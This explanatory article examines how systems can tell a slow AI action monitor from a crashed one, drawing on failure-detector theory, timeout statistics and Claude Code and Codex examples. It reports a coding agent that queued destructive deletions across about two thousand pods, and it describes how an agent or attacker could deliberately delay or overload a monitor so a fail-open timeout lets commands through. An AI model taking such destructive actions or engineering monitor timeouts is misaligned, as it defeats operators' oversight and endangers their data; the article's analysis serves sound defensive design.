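# Telling a slow AI monitor from a dead one when the delay may be deliberate

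## What can it mean when an AI monitor does not answer?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands on a computer, editing files and sending requests over the internet. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so developers often add a second program, called a monitor, to check them. The monitor receives an action, usually with part of the conversation that led to it, and returns a verdict of allow or block. Many monitors are now AI models themselves, because whether a command is harmful often depends on its context. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of uploading code, which is routine if the code goes to the team's private repository but a leak if it goes to a public one.

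Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its auto mode, a second model, the classifier, examines the agent's risky actions before they run. Once, inside Anthropic, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs) and queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of GPUs' worth of training jobs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a separate reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Developers optimise the agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a walled-off area where the agent may act freely. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which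 refused 7.

Both of these monitors must answer before the action runs, but other monitors review actions afterwards. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes monitors that read transcripts of what AI companies' internal agents have already done and pass anything suspicious to human reviewers. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, uses "real-time failure detection" to mean automated systems that follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and either halt it or call in a person.

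When an agent must wait for a monitor's verdict before it can proceed, a missing verdict becomes obvious within seconds. But a monitor that reports only suspicious activity is also silent when nothing is wrong, so its failure can look like a clean record.

### A coding agent that waits for permission

Take a coding agent at work on a company's software. It may read files and edit its own working folder freely, but every risky command waits for a verdict. Risky commands include deleting stored data in bulk, sending sensitive files outside the company and putting new code into production, all of which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists among the actions that Claude Code's classifier blocks by default. The monitor's median answer takes 2 seconds, so half of the verdicts come at least that fast. A few take far longer. The system that connects the agent to the monitor waits at most 30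 seconds. (These figures are illustrative and describe no particular product.)

The 30-second limit is a timeout, the longest the system waits for a verdict, or for a sign that the monitor is still running, before it acts without a verdict. The action it then takes is called its fallback. A fail-open fallback lets the command run unchecked, while a fail-closed one blocks it until a verdict comes. Other fallbacks, such as asking a person, are compromises between these two, and products differ in which they use. A timeout is not a verdict, and according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex tells its agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

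The same problem arises outside AI. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, can have an outside program check a change before accepting it. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the operator gives that program between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, with 10 as the default, and chooses what happens if time runs out. "Ignore" lets the change through and "Fail", the default, rejects it. Security specialists tend to distrust the permissive choice. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers products designed to fall back to a less secure state than necessary after an error. According to MITRE, designers usually do this to keep things working and so hold down administration and support costs.

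The system can learn about the monitor from heartbeats as well as verdicts. Heartbeats are messages that a process sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. Kubernetes' *Node Status* describes a typical scheme in which each machine renews a small record every 10 seconds, and the system marks the machine's condition as "Unknown" after 50 seconds without an update.

*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, a 1996 paper by Chandra and Toueg that supplies much of the subject's vocabulary, defines a crash as a process stopping prematurely and for good. Other processes cannot observe a crash directly. They can only suspect one, and the suspicion is false if the process is still running. In the scheme the paper sketches, each process keeps a list of suspects. It adds another process to the list when that process's heartbeats fail to arrive in time. If a heartbeat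 arrives later, it removes the process from the list and allows it a longer timeout from then on.

### Four states behind the same silence

At the thirty-first second the system has a command, no verdict and no explanation. Four quite different situations could have produced this.

The monitor may have crashed, in which case it will never return a verdict. If the system knew this, it should immediately stop waiting and submit the command to a spare monitor or a newly started replacement. The command should stay on hold in the meantime, because the crash is not evidence that the command is safe.

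The monitor may still be working. Perhaps it has a long conversation to read, or many agents are using it at once. In that case, the right response is to wait. Restarting the monitor would discard the work it has already done, and if it is slow because of load, resending the request would add to that load.

The network may have delayed or lost a message, either the command on its way to the monitor or the verdict on its way back. If the message is late, waiting longer is enough, but if it is lost, waiting won't help and the system should request the verdict again. Requesting a verdict twice doesn't carry the risk of running a command twice, because a verdict by itself doesn't delete or send anything. A monitor that records its verdicts can also return the earlier one without repeating the work.

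Or the monitor may be running without doing its job, which engineers call a partial failure or a "gray failure". For instance, the part of the program that sends heartbeats might be healthy while the part that produces verdicts is stuck. Huang, Guo and colleagues, in *Gray Failure*, drew on experience with large cloud systems and concluded that major breakdowns there tend to come from subtle faults of this kind rather than from components that stop. Li and Huang (2024), in a later conference talk also called *Gray Failure*, add that a system's failure detectors, which decide which processes to suspect, may miss the problem. If the system does detect it, it should take the monitor out of service despite its heartbeats. Someone should then recheck the verdicts the monitor gave before it fell silent, because the fault may have started earlier.

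Sometimes the system can detect why it has no verdict, and the sensible response depends on the cause. Anthropic's *Error reference* lists several causes for Claude Code's classifier. When the classifier's model is overloaded, the advice is to wait a few seconds and try again. When the software cannot interpret the classifier's reply, an immediate retry usually works. When the conversation is too long for the classifier to read at once, retrying cannot work, because the conversation only gets longer. The software then asks the user to decide, or abandons the run if no user is present.

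Silence alone does not show why a monitor has not answered. Heartbeats help somewhat, because a monitor that sent one a second ago has probably not crashed, but it could still be slow, stuck or cut off in one direction. If the heartbeats have stopped too, the network may have lost them along with the verdict. The problem is theoretical as well as practical, since Chandra and Toueg trace a well-known impossibility proof to the difficulty of telling a crashed process from a very slow one.

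### Two ways to guess wrong

Any action the system takes at 30 seconds is therefore based on a guess about whether the monitor is still running. The system can treat a live monitor as dead or keep waiting for a dead one.

Suppose the agent tries to delete a directory, and the monitor needs 34 seconds to work out that the directory holds the only copy of a customer's data. The system stops waiting after 30 seconds. If it fails open, the deletion runs, and the "block" verdict arrives four seconds later, when the data are already gone. If it fails closed, the data survive, but the same rule also stops harmless commands whose verdicts are slow. The agent must then try again, find another route or leave the task unfinished. Mistaking a slow component for a dead one can also trigger unnecessary repairs. Kubernetes, for example, may evict the programs on a machine that has stopped responding, even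 if the machine was only cut off for a minute.

When a monitor does not answer, blocking a safe command often does less harm than letting a dangerous one through. Over months, though, needless blocking can undermine the monitor, because people switch off checks that get in their way. Trębacz and colleagues report that the restrictions in Codex's older, manual mode frustrated users, some of whom moved to a mode with no enforced limits. A "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users had approved in advance every command that begins with the word "python", which covers almost anything. Anthropic found the same habit among its customers. 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks altogether or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. These findings concern prompts that a human has to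 answer, so it is only a plausible guess that people would react in much the same way to a monitor that keeps timing out.

Waiting on a dead monitor wastes time. If the system doesn't keep track of past timeouts, every risky command takes the full 30 seconds instead of the median of about 2. Forty such commands take 20 minutes instead of 80 seconds, and the system still has to use its fallback after each wait. With no timeout, the agent would wait forever. The delay can also do harm if the pending command would have stopped a faulty release or completed a half-finished change to a database.

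When a monitor reviews transcripts afterwards, the agent doesn't wait for it. If the monitor stops answering, the agent keeps working while unread transcripts pile up, and a harmful action in them goes unnoticed for longer. GovAI recommends that companies publish the time between an attack and its detection, and a monitor that has failed without anyone knowing makes that time longer.

Shortening the timeout reduces the time spent waiting for dead monitors but causes more slow ones to be mistaken for dead. The right timeout depends on how often monitors are slow and how often they are dead, and on whether anyone could deliberately cause either condition.

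### Who might control the delay

Usually, nobody delays the answer deliberately. Anthropic says requests to its models time out because of high load, very large responses, and slow networks or proxies (machines that relay traffic). These delays can be long and clustered, but they do not depend on what the system will do when the timer runs out. An operator can measure them for a month and expect the next month to be roughly similar.

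That expectation fails under adversarial timing, in which an attacker chooses delays to exploit how the system reacts to them. The monitor's silence can help the attacker run a forbidden command if the system fails open, or stop the agent's work if it fails closed.

An outsider may have caused the silence through the content or traffic they send. Coding agents read web pages, files and the output of other programs, much of it written by strangers, and some of that material can reach the monitor. An outsider may also be able to send enough traffic to a shared service to slow it for everybody. MITRE gives an older example of an attacker getting around a protection by overloading it. A network switch normally uses a table of addresses to send each message only to the machine that should get it. An attacker who overfills the table can make some switches fall back to broadcasting every message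 to all connected machines, including the attacker's.

Someone on the network between the system and the monitor has more direct control. They can delay or drop the monitor's verdict even when encryption keeps them from reading or forging it, and from the system's side the result looks like an ordinary bad connection.

The last candidate is the agent itself. It writes the commands that the monitor must judge and much of the conversation around them, so it has some influence over how much the monitor has to read. Anthropic documents a conversation that exceeds the classifier's limit as one reason for a missing verdict. An agent can cause this unintentionally, since long tasks produce long conversations. It could also be acting for an outsider, if instructions hidden in a web page have taken over its behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues do watch for attempts by Codex to game its reviewer. They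 describe stopping a run after repeated denials, which deals with an agent that keeps asking until it gets approval. An agent that made its reviewer slow would produce timeouts, which OpenAI reports separately from denials.

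## Can any timeout tell a slow monitor from a dead one?

A timeout can tell a slow monitor from a dead one only if no live monitor ever takes longer than the timeout. The 30-second timeout in the coding-agent example came with no such guarantee. A longer timeout would help only if the delays have a limit and the person choosing the timeout knows that limit.

### Three assumptions about delay

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), sorted systems by two limits. Δ (delta) is the longest time a message can take to arrive. Φ (phi) caps how many times faster one process can run than another, so a live process cannot fall arbitrarily far behind. In a synchronous system, both limits exist and the designer knows them beforehand. An asynchronous system has neither limit, so a message may take a second or a year, and a process may pause for a month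 between two steps, even though nothing has failed.

Many real systems behave well for long stretches and badly now and then, which fits neither description. Dwork and colleagues therefore defined two versions of a partially synchronous system. In one, the limits exist but nobody knows their values. In the other, the designer knows the values, but they hold only from some unknown moment, the "global stabilization time". Before that moment, messages can arrive late or not at all. Chandra and Toueg later combined the two into a version where the limits are unknown and hold only from an unknown moment. Larrea, Fernández and Arévalo (2004) point out in *On the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors in Partially Synchronous Systems* that every system that fits either original version also fits the combined one. A method that works under the combined version therefore works under all three.

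Dwork and colleagues suggest thinking of each case as a game between a designer and an adversary, where what matters is who moves first. In a synchronous system the adversary names Δ and the designer then writes a protocol to suit it. If the limit is unknown, the designer has to write the protocol first, and the adversary picks Δ afterwards. If the limit holds only eventually, the adversary names Δ, the designer writes the protocol, and the adversary then chooses when Δ starts to hold. (The adversary here is only a way of describing the worst case.)

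In a synchronous system, where message and processing times have known limits, a timeout can tell a slow monitor from a dead one. Suppose a message between the system and the monitor never takes more than 1 second, and a live monitor never needs more than 40 seconds to judge a command. A live monitor's verdict then arrives within 42 seconds. If none has arrived by second 43, the monitor has crashed, provided crashes are the only possible fault. The operator in the example has no such limit to rely on, since a median of 2 seconds doesn't limit how long the slowest answer can take.

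Dwork and colleagues reject picking a plausible delay bound Δ and declaring anything slower faulty, because if the guess is too small, every process in the system could soon count as faulty. They also decline to assume a probability distribution that would let someone estimate Δ by experiment. Operators can usually measure their delays, so the theory deliberately assumes harsher conditions than those in everyday practice. Its results hold even when past measurements don't predict future delays.

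### Two runs that look the same

Without a known limit on delay, a short argument rules out a perfect timeout. It compares two possible histories of the same system.

In the first history, the system sends a command to the monitor at second 0, and the monitor crashes immediately and never replies. Any useful rule must eventually stop waiting, at some second T.

In the second history, the system sends the same command at second 0 and the monitor is healthy, but the network delays everything the monitor sends until second T + 1. At second T the system has received nothing, just as in the first history, and its clock shows the same time. The rule can use only that information, so the system gives up at second T here too, one second before the verdict arrives.

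Any rule that declares the monitor dead in the first history will therefore also do so in the second, where the monitor is only slow. The only way to avoid this mistake for every possible delay is to wait forever, which means never detecting the dead monitor in the first history.

Raising T doesn't help, because a longer delay defeats the longer timeout. Heartbeats don't help either, because the monitor could crash just after sending one in the first history, and the network could hold back all the later ones in the second. Basing the timeout on past response times also fails, because those times are the same in both histories. Randomizing the rule doesn't solve the problem. If the rule is certain to give up on a dead monitor eventually, there is some time by which it has done so with 99% probability, and if a live monitor's response is delayed longer than that, the rule will wrongly give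 up on it 99% of the time. Only information from outside the exchange can distinguish the two histories. A known limit on delay would be enough, because it would make the second history impossible for a large enough T. A report from the monitor's own machine that the process has exited would also be enough, although the absence of such a report would prove nothing.

The argument also holds in partially synchronous systems. If the limit is unknown, it may be longer than T, and if the limit holds only eventually, it may not yet hold at second T. Larrea and colleagues proved a stronger version for systems of many processes. Under partial synchrony, no failure detector can guarantee that at least one correct process is never suspected, even if at most one process can crash.

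### What the theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson adds

A better-known impossibility result concerns the consensus problem, in which several processes each start with a value and must all agree on one. An operator would face this problem if they ran several copies of a monitor, in case one failed, and required the copies to agree on a single verdict.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), proved that in a completely asynchronous system no deterministic consensus protocol can guarantee a decision if even one process might crash. The result holds even if the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, though perhaps very late, and only one process has to decide eventually. The proof assumes that the processes have no synchronized clocks, and so can't use timeouts, and that they have no way to detect a crash.

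The proof builds a run in which no copy ever decides. A state of the system is open if both outcomes, "allow" and "block", are still possible from it. The proof first shows that some starting state is open. The starting states can be arranged in a line from "every copy begins with allow" to "every copy begins with block", changing one copy's value at a time. If none of them were open, two neighbours that differ in only one copy would lead to different outcomes. But if that copy took no part, the others could run identically from both states and reach the same outcome, which is a contradiction.

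The second step shows that from an open state the network can always deliver the oldest waiting message, perhaps after a few others, and leave the system in an open state again. Otherwise the outcome would depend on what one particular copy did at one particular moment, and if that copy then stopped responding, the others would have to decide without information about what it had done. Repeating the second step forever gives a run in which every copy keeps working and every message arrives, but the copies never reach a decision. The protocol can fail to decide in this way even when no copy crashes, because it must allow for the possibility that one will.

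The theorem establishes only that a protocol of this kind can fail to finish, and it gives no estimate of how often that will happen. People sometimes take it to mean that computers cannot reach agreement over an unreliable network, but Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result does not show such problems to be unsolvable in practice. They called for more realistic assumptions about timing and for looser requirements, such as reaching a decision with probability 1. They also included a protocol that always decides if a majority of the processes are alive at the start and none dies afterward.

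When one system waits for one monitor, no agreement is needed, so the two histories fully explain the problem. The theorem matters once an operator adds copies for reliability, because the copies must then agree even though they can't tell whether a silent copy is slow or dead.

### How wrong may a detector be?

Chandra and Toueg responded by dropping the requirement that a failure detector make no mistakes and working out which mistakes are tolerable. They judge a detector by its completeness, which concerns the crashes it catches, and its accuracy, which concerns the live processes it leaves alone. Neither property is useful by itself, because a detector can catch every crash by suspecting every process, or avoid all false suspicions by suspecting none.

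Completeness can be strong or weak. Under strong completeness, every correct process (one that never crashes) eventually suspects every crashed process permanently. Under weak completeness, at least one correct process does so for each crashed process. Weak completeness is easy to turn into strong completeness, as *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2020) describes. Each process regularly sends its list of suspects to all the others, which add those names to their own lists and remove the sender's, since the message shows that the sender was alive when it sent it.

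There are four grades of accuracy:

- Strong accuracy: nobody suspects a process before it crashes.
- Weak accuracy: there is at least one correct process that nobody ever suspects.
- Eventual strong accuracy: from some moment on, no correct process suspects another correct process.
- Eventual weak accuracy: from some moment on, there is at least one correct process that no correct process suspects.

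Two levels of completeness and four of accuracy make eight classes of failure detector. These reduce to four because sharing suspicions makes each weakly complete class equivalent to its strongly complete counterpart.

| Class | False suspicions | Can timeouts provide it under partial synchrony? | Crashes that consensus can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | None | No | Any number short of all |
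| Strong | One correct process always escapes them | No | Any number short of all |
| Eventually perfect | None after some unknown moment | Yes | Fewer than half |
| Eventually strong | One correct process escapes them after some unknown moment | Yes | Fewer than half |

With one monitor and one system watching it, most of these distinctions disappear. "Some correct process" and "every correct process" can only mean the monitor, so the detector is either perfect or eventually perfect. The two histories rule out a perfect detector unless the operator knows a limit on delay.

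### A timeout that grows after each mistake

Chandra and Toueg prove that their heartbeat scheme gives an eventually perfect detector under partial synchrony. Each process keeps a separate timeout for every other process. When it receives a late heartbeat from a process it suspects, it stops suspecting that process and lengthens the timeout for it by one tick of its own clock.

The half of the proof that covers crashes is simple. A crashed monitor stops sending heartbeats, and the last ones still in transit eventually arrive. The system then times out once more and suspects the monitor permanently, because no further heartbeat arrives to clear the suspicion.

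The other half concerns a monitor that stays alive. Each false suspicion of it ends with a heartbeat and a longer timeout. Under partial synchrony, the delays have a limit from some moment on, even if nobody knows the limit or the moment. If false suspicions kept occurring, the timeout would eventually exceed the longest wait a live monitor can need, and no more false suspicions would be possible. There can therefore be only finitely many, and after the heartbeat that ends the last one, the system never suspects the monitor again.

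As a made-up example, suppose the timeout starts at 30 seconds and grows by one second after each mistake, and that once the network has settled, the gap between a live monitor's heartbeats never exceeds 47 seconds. The system can still make 17 mistakes after that point, one at each timeout from 30 to 46 seconds. Aspnes describes a faster-growing variant in which each process sends test messages and suspects any process that takes more than twice the longest round trip seen so far. If the slowest reply so far took 15 seconds, the limit is 30. A single reply after 34 seconds raises it to 68, so later delays of up to 47 seconds cause no more mistakes, but the system takes longer to respond to real crashes. The timeout never shrinks in either version, so a single hour of long delays, which someone could cause deliberately, can leave the system permanently slow to notice a dead monitor. How much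 of that slowness to accept depends on measured delays and on how much harm each kind of error does.

In *A Case Study on Parametric Verification of Failure Detectors*, Tran, Konnov and Widder (2021) checked Chandra and Toueg's algorithm by machine. They first proved that, for symmetric algorithms like this one, a result for two processes holds for any number. They then used the proof tool Ivy to verify the algorithm for any values of Δ and Φ, in the version of partial synchrony where these limits are unknown but hold from the start. They note that the algorithm fails in an asynchronous system, because heartbeats from a live process might always arrive just after the timeout, however long it has grown.

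The proof guarantees that there will be a last false suspicion but puts no limit on when it will come. Nobody watching the system can tell that it has passed, because a quiet month looks the same whether the network has settled for good or is about to become unstable again. Chandra and Toueg concede that no real system keeps such properties forever, but add that they only need to last until the task at hand is finished. For consensus, that can be quite short. In the simplified model that Dwork and colleagues use, where processes exchange messages in rounds, N processes decide within 4(N + 1) rounds of stabilization if they can only crash or lose messages. Five processes would need at most 24 rounds after the network stabilizes, but nobody can predict when that will happen.

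### Why consensus survives endless false suspicions

Chandra and Toueg showed that processes can reach consensus using an eventually strong failure detector, even if it falsely suspects most of the live processes forever, as long as more than half of all processes stay correct. For example, five copies of a monitor might have to agree on one verdict. They proceed in rounds, and a different copy acts as coordinator in each round.

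1. Every copy sends the coordinator its current preference, marked with the number of the round in which it adopted that preference.
2. The coordinator waits for three of the five messages, picks the preference with the highest round number and proposes it to everyone.
3. Each copy waits until it either receives the proposal or suspects the coordinator. In the first case it adopts the proposal and sends an acknowledgement. In the second it sends a refusal, and either way it moves on to the next round.
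4. The coordinator waits for three replies. If they are all acknowledgements, it announces the decision.

Suppose the coordinator of round 4 collects three acknowledgements for "block". Every later coordinator must hear from three copies before proposing, and any two groups of three out of five share a member, so at least one copy reports "block" with round number 4 or higher. Since "block" was the only proposal in round 4, the coordinator of round 5 can only propose "block" again, and the same reasoning applies to each later round. A false suspicion causes a refusal and perhaps another round, but it cannot change the proposal. Eventual weak accuracy guarantees that a live coordinator will get through a round without anyone suspecting it, and the copies then finish.

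The majority is essential. If a protocol runs on four copies and must survive two crashes, any two copies must be able to decide alone, because the other two might be dead. When the network delays all messages between two pairs, each pair suspects that the other has crashed, and one may decide "allow" while the other decides "block". Both decisions stand even after the messages get through and the suspicions are withdrawn.

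Computer scientists call this the division between safety and liveness. A safety property rules out bad results, such as two different decisions, while a liveness property guarantees that something useful eventually happens. If the detector malfunctions forever, Chandra and Toueg's protocol can lose liveness but never safety. Dwork and colleagues explain why any protocol designed for a network that eventually stabilizes has this feature. A safety violation would happen at a definite moment, and the network might stabilize right after it, so the protocol would have failed in a run it was supposed to handle.

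### When suspicion is a reason to act

The protection comes from limiting the effect of a suspicion. A copy that suspects the coordinator stops waiting for it, but every decision still requires three acknowledgements to have arrived.

With a fail-open timeout, by contrast, suspecting the monitor is enough to let the command through. In the earlier deletion example, the "block" verdict took 34 seconds. With the growing timeout, the system would suspect the monitor at 30 seconds, run the deletion, receive the verdict, withdraw the suspicion and wait 31 seconds next time. The failure detector would have behaved exactly as the proof requires, but the customer's data would be gone. A guarantee of finitely many mistakes helps little when a single mistake can do this much damage.

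Like the consensus protocol, a fail-closed timeout stays safe when a suspicion is false. The command runs only after an "allow" verdict arrives, so a mistake delays the work without letting anything through unchecked. The delay is a loss of liveness in the technical sense and can be serious, but the system can recover when the verdict arrives. Consensus only makes the copies agree on a value that one of them proposed, which is less than an overseer wants, because all five may agree on a bad value.

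Some systems shut down any process they suspect has crashed. Chandra and Toueg describe how Isis, a toolkit for building fault-tolerant software, does this by removing the process from its group, which in effect forces it to crash. The detector therefore never appears wrong to the programs running on top. But each mistake removes a working process, so Isis needed long timeouts, more than ten seconds in the version of the time, whereas Chandra and Toueg's own protocols could use timeouts close to the average delay. An operator could do the same with a slow monitor by shutting it down and ignoring anything it had still to send. This would settle which monitor is in charge, but it would not undo a command that has already run, and it would discard the verdict that might have shown the command to be dangerous.

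### When only a perfect detector will do

A fail-open operator would like a guarantee of getting either the monitor's verdict or proof that no verdict will ever come. Theorists have studied almost exactly this problem, which they call terminating reliable broadcast. One designated process is supposed to send a message, and every correct process must end up with either the message or a notice that the sender is faulty. The notice may appear only if the sender is faulty.

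Chandra and Toueg report that a perfect detector solves this problem and that none of the other three classes can, even if at most one process may crash. Aspnes explains that if the processes suspect the sender from the beginning, they can either wait, possibly forever, for a sender that is dead, or finish without it and be wrong about a sender that was only slow. These are the same two histories as before. Timeouts cannot provide a perfect detector under partial synchrony, so they cannot provide this guarantee either, and the operator needs a real, known limit on delay.

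In *A Realistic Look At Failure Detectors*, Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and Guerraoui (2002) found that consensus also requires a perfect failure detector when any number of processes may crash, so a majority may not survive. They studied uniform consensus, in which no two processes may decide differently, even if one later crashes. Oversight needs this form because a monitor copy that returns "allow" and then crashes may already have let the command run.

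They answer that the detector must be perfect, and their proof has two parts. First, a process can't safely decide until it has heard, directly or through others, from every process still alive. If it left one out, all the others might crash right after the decision, and the remaining process might decide differently. So any process missing from a decision must have crashed. Second, the processes can run consensus repeatedly and suspect any process missing from a decision, which gives them a detector that never suspects a live process. Any detector good enough for the task therefore contains the information of a perfect one.

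This seems to clash with the table, where a strong detector also copes with any number of crashes short of all. Delporte-Gallet and colleagues resolve the conflict by excluding detectors that can foresee the future, which Chandra and Toueg's definitions technically permit. One example is Marabout, which lists from the outset every process that will ever crash. If a detector without foresight falsely suspects a process, all the others may still crash. The suspect would then be the only correct process left, violating the requirement that at least one correct process is never suspected. A strong detector without foresight must therefore be perfect. Delporte-Gallet and colleagues suggest that this may explain why so many reliable systems, such as Isis, use a membership service that expels suspects.

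The majority condition does not help a system with one monitor. A majority of two processes is both of them, so Chandra and Toueg's protocol would tolerate no crashes. Adding copies of the monitor would let the protocol tolerate some, provided the operator has reason to believe that most of the copies will not fail together.

### Monitors that send heartbeats but no verdicts

Everything so far assumes that a process either works or stops completely. Doudou, Garbinato and colleagues (1999) extended failure detectors to cover mute processes, which stop sending the messages their algorithm requires but may still send others, including "I am alive". They class muteness as a malicious failure, meaning that the process departs from its instructions instead of merely halting. A mute monitor would stop sending verdicts. The stuck monitor with healthy heartbeats, described earlier as a partial failure,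 is mute in this sense whether or not anybody intended it.

The growing timeout would never flag such a monitor, because its heartbeats keep arriving. A muteness detector has to check for the messages the algorithm requires. Doudou and colleagues specify such a detector and show how to build it under partial synchrony. With it, a consensus algorithm designed for crashes and an eventually strong detector needs only a simple modification to handle mute processes too.

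A muteness detector for a monitor would start its clock when the system submits a command and stop it only when a verdict arrives. The two histories apply here as well, since a verdict can be late for innocent reasons, and verdicts probably vary in timing far more than heartbeats do. The detector also cannot tell a careful verdict from a careless one, so a monitor that promptly answers "allow" to every command passes. If a monitor reports only suspicious activity, no message is ever due, so the detector has nothing to time.

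## How long should the timeout be when nobody is causing the delay?

No timeout is safe against every possible delay, but if nobody is causing the delays on purpose, an operator can record how long the monitor usually takes and choose a timeout that expires too early at a tolerable rate. Amazon does this for calls between its services. According to AWS's *Timeouts, retries and backoff with jitter*, its engineers pick an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and set the timeout at the matching response time, which in that example is the one that 99.9% of requests stay under. A much shorter timeout causes needless retries, which can turn a small slowdown into an outage.

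### Measuring speed and accuracy

Chandra and Toueg's guarantees concern what a failure detector does eventually. A detector that takes an hour to notice a crash can satisfy them, but it is useless to a program that has to make many decisions a minute. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, therefore proposed three measures that put numbers on a detector's performance:

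- Detection time: how long after a crash the lasting suspicion begins.
- Mistake recurrence time: how long it is from the start of one false suspicion to the start of the next.
- Mistake duration: how long a false suspicion lasts before the detector withdraws it.

Describing a detector's accuracy takes two measures. Suppose two detectors watch a healthy process. The first alternates between 12 seconds of trust and 4 of suspicion, and the second between 3 seconds of trust and 1 of suspicion. Both are right 75% of the time, but the second makes four times as many mistakes, which matters a lot if every mistake triggers a restart. A third detector that alternates between 8 seconds of each makes mistakes as often as the first but is right only half the time. Chen and colleagues show that their two accuracy measures are enough to calculate the others, including the share of time the detector is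 right.

### A heartbeat detector with a guaranteed detection time

In the usual heartbeat scheme, the system restarts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. Chen and colleagues found two faults in this. An unusually fast heartbeat starts the timer early, so the next one can miss the deadline even if its own delay is normal. If the monitor crashes just after sending a slow heartbeat, the timer restarts only when that heartbeat arrives. The worst-case detection time is therefore the timeout plus the longest possible message delay, which can be orders of magnitude longer than the average delay.

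Their own detector bases its deadlines on when the monitor sends heartbeats. The monitor sends heartbeat number i at time i·η, where η (eta) is the sending interval. The system makes its i-th check at time i·η + δ, where δ (delta) is an allowance for delay that the operator chooses. If heartbeat i or any later one has arrived by then, the system trusts the monitor until the next check. Otherwise, it suspects the monitor until such a heartbeat arrives. This version requires the two machines to have synchronized clocks.

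Detection takes longest when the monitor crashes immediately after sending a heartbeat. That heartbeat can preserve trust only until the check that comes η + δ after it was sent, so detection never takes more than η + δ, however slow or unreliable the network is.

The rate of mistakes does depend on the network. Let p_L be the chance that the network loses a message and D the delay of a message that arrives. At the i-th check, heartbeat i + j has had δ − j·η seconds to arrive, so the chance that it is still missing is

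p_j = p_L + (1 − p_L) · P(D > δ − j·η).

Multiplying these chances for all the heartbeats sent by then gives u, the chance that none has arrived. A new false suspicion also requires that the system trusted the monitor until that moment, which means heartbeat i − 1 arrived in time. This has probability q₀, so a false suspicion begins at any check with probability q₀·u. Checks come every η seconds, so the average time between false suspicions is η / (q₀·u).

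Chen and colleagues work through a case in which the operator wants to detect crashes within 30 seconds, make at most one mistake a month on average and correct mistakes within a minute on average. The network loses 1% of messages and delays the rest by 0.02 seconds on average. Their procedure sets the interval between heartbeats (η) at 9.97 seconds and the time allowed for each to arrive (δ) at 20.03 seconds. At each check, the three most recent relevant heartbeats have had about 20 seconds, 10 seconds and 0.09 seconds to arrive. The first two each have a 1% chance of being missing, which happens only if the network lost them, and the third is missing about 2.1% of the time. All three are missing about twice in a million checks, or about once every 55 days, and the monitor then makes a mistake.

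If the clocks are not synchronized, the system can estimate when the next heartbeat is due and add a fixed safety margin. To make the estimate, it averages how long after their scheduled sending times the last n heartbeats arrived, then adds that average to the next scheduled sending time (Reis and Vieira, 2017, *Quality of Service of an Asynchronous Crash-Recovery Leader Election Algorithm*). In simulations by Chen and colleagues, averaging over only the last 30 heartbeats worked practically as well as knowing the expected arrival times exactly.

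### Is the silent monitor dead?

The same measures apply to a detector that times verdicts instead of heartbeats. The coding agent can serve as an example again, with invented figures. The monitor's response times follow a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. The median is 2 seconds and sigma, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, is 1, so about two-thirds of verdicts take between 0.7 and 5.4 seconds. The system requests 1,000 checks a day, and on 1 check in 10,000 the monitor crashes before answering.

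A 30-second answer takes 15 times the median. The natural logarithm of 15 is 2.71, and 0.34% of a bell curve lies more than 2.71 standard deviations above its middle. About 3.4 live verdicts a day therefore miss a 30-second timeout. The same calculation for longer timeouts gives:

| Timeout | False suspicions a day | Average time between them | Average further wait for the late verdict | Chance that a silent monitor is dead |
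|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 3.4 | 7 hours | 13 s | 3% |
| 60 s | 0.34 | 3 days | 20 s | 23% |
| 120 s | 0.02 | 47 days | 34 s | 83% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. If c is the chance of a crash on one check and s is the share of live verdicts slower than the timeout, then

P(dead | silent) = c / (c + (1 − c)·s).

With a 30-second timeout, the probability that a monitor that times out has crashed is 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.00338), or about 0.029. Over 100 days, the system requests 100,000 checks, and the monitor crashes on 10 of them. Another 338 checks time out although the monitor is alive, so crashes cause only 10 of the 348 timeouts. Crashes cause 10 of 44 timeouts if the limit is 60 seconds, and 10 of 12 if it is 120 seconds.

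An operator who restarts the monitor after 30 seconds of silence would therefore interrupt about 34 working monitors for every dead one replaced. The result depends as much on the crash rate as on the timeout. If crashes were ten times as common, the chance that a monitor silent for 30 seconds was dead would rise from 3% to 23%.

The figures for long timeouts are also the least certain. Only about one verdict in 47,000 from a live monitor takes more than 120 seconds, so a month of records will probably contain none, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If sigma were 1.2 instead of 1, false suspicions at 120 seconds would be 15 times as frequent, and the chance that a silent monitor was dead would fall from 83% to 24%. A month of records would be enough to estimate sigma well if response times were log-normal, but real response times may not follow a log-normal curve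 at such long delays.

Chen and colleagues offer a more cautious alternative that needs only the mean E and variance V of the delay. For any distribution, and any t above the mean, the chance of a delay longer than t is at most V / (V + (t − E)²). In the example the mean is 3.3 seconds and the variance is 18.7, so at most 2.6% of live verdicts can take longer than 30 seconds. To keep false timeouts at Amazon's 0.1%, an operator relying only on this bound would have to wait 140 seconds, compared with 44 seconds if they trusted the log-normal curve.

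### A degree of suspicion

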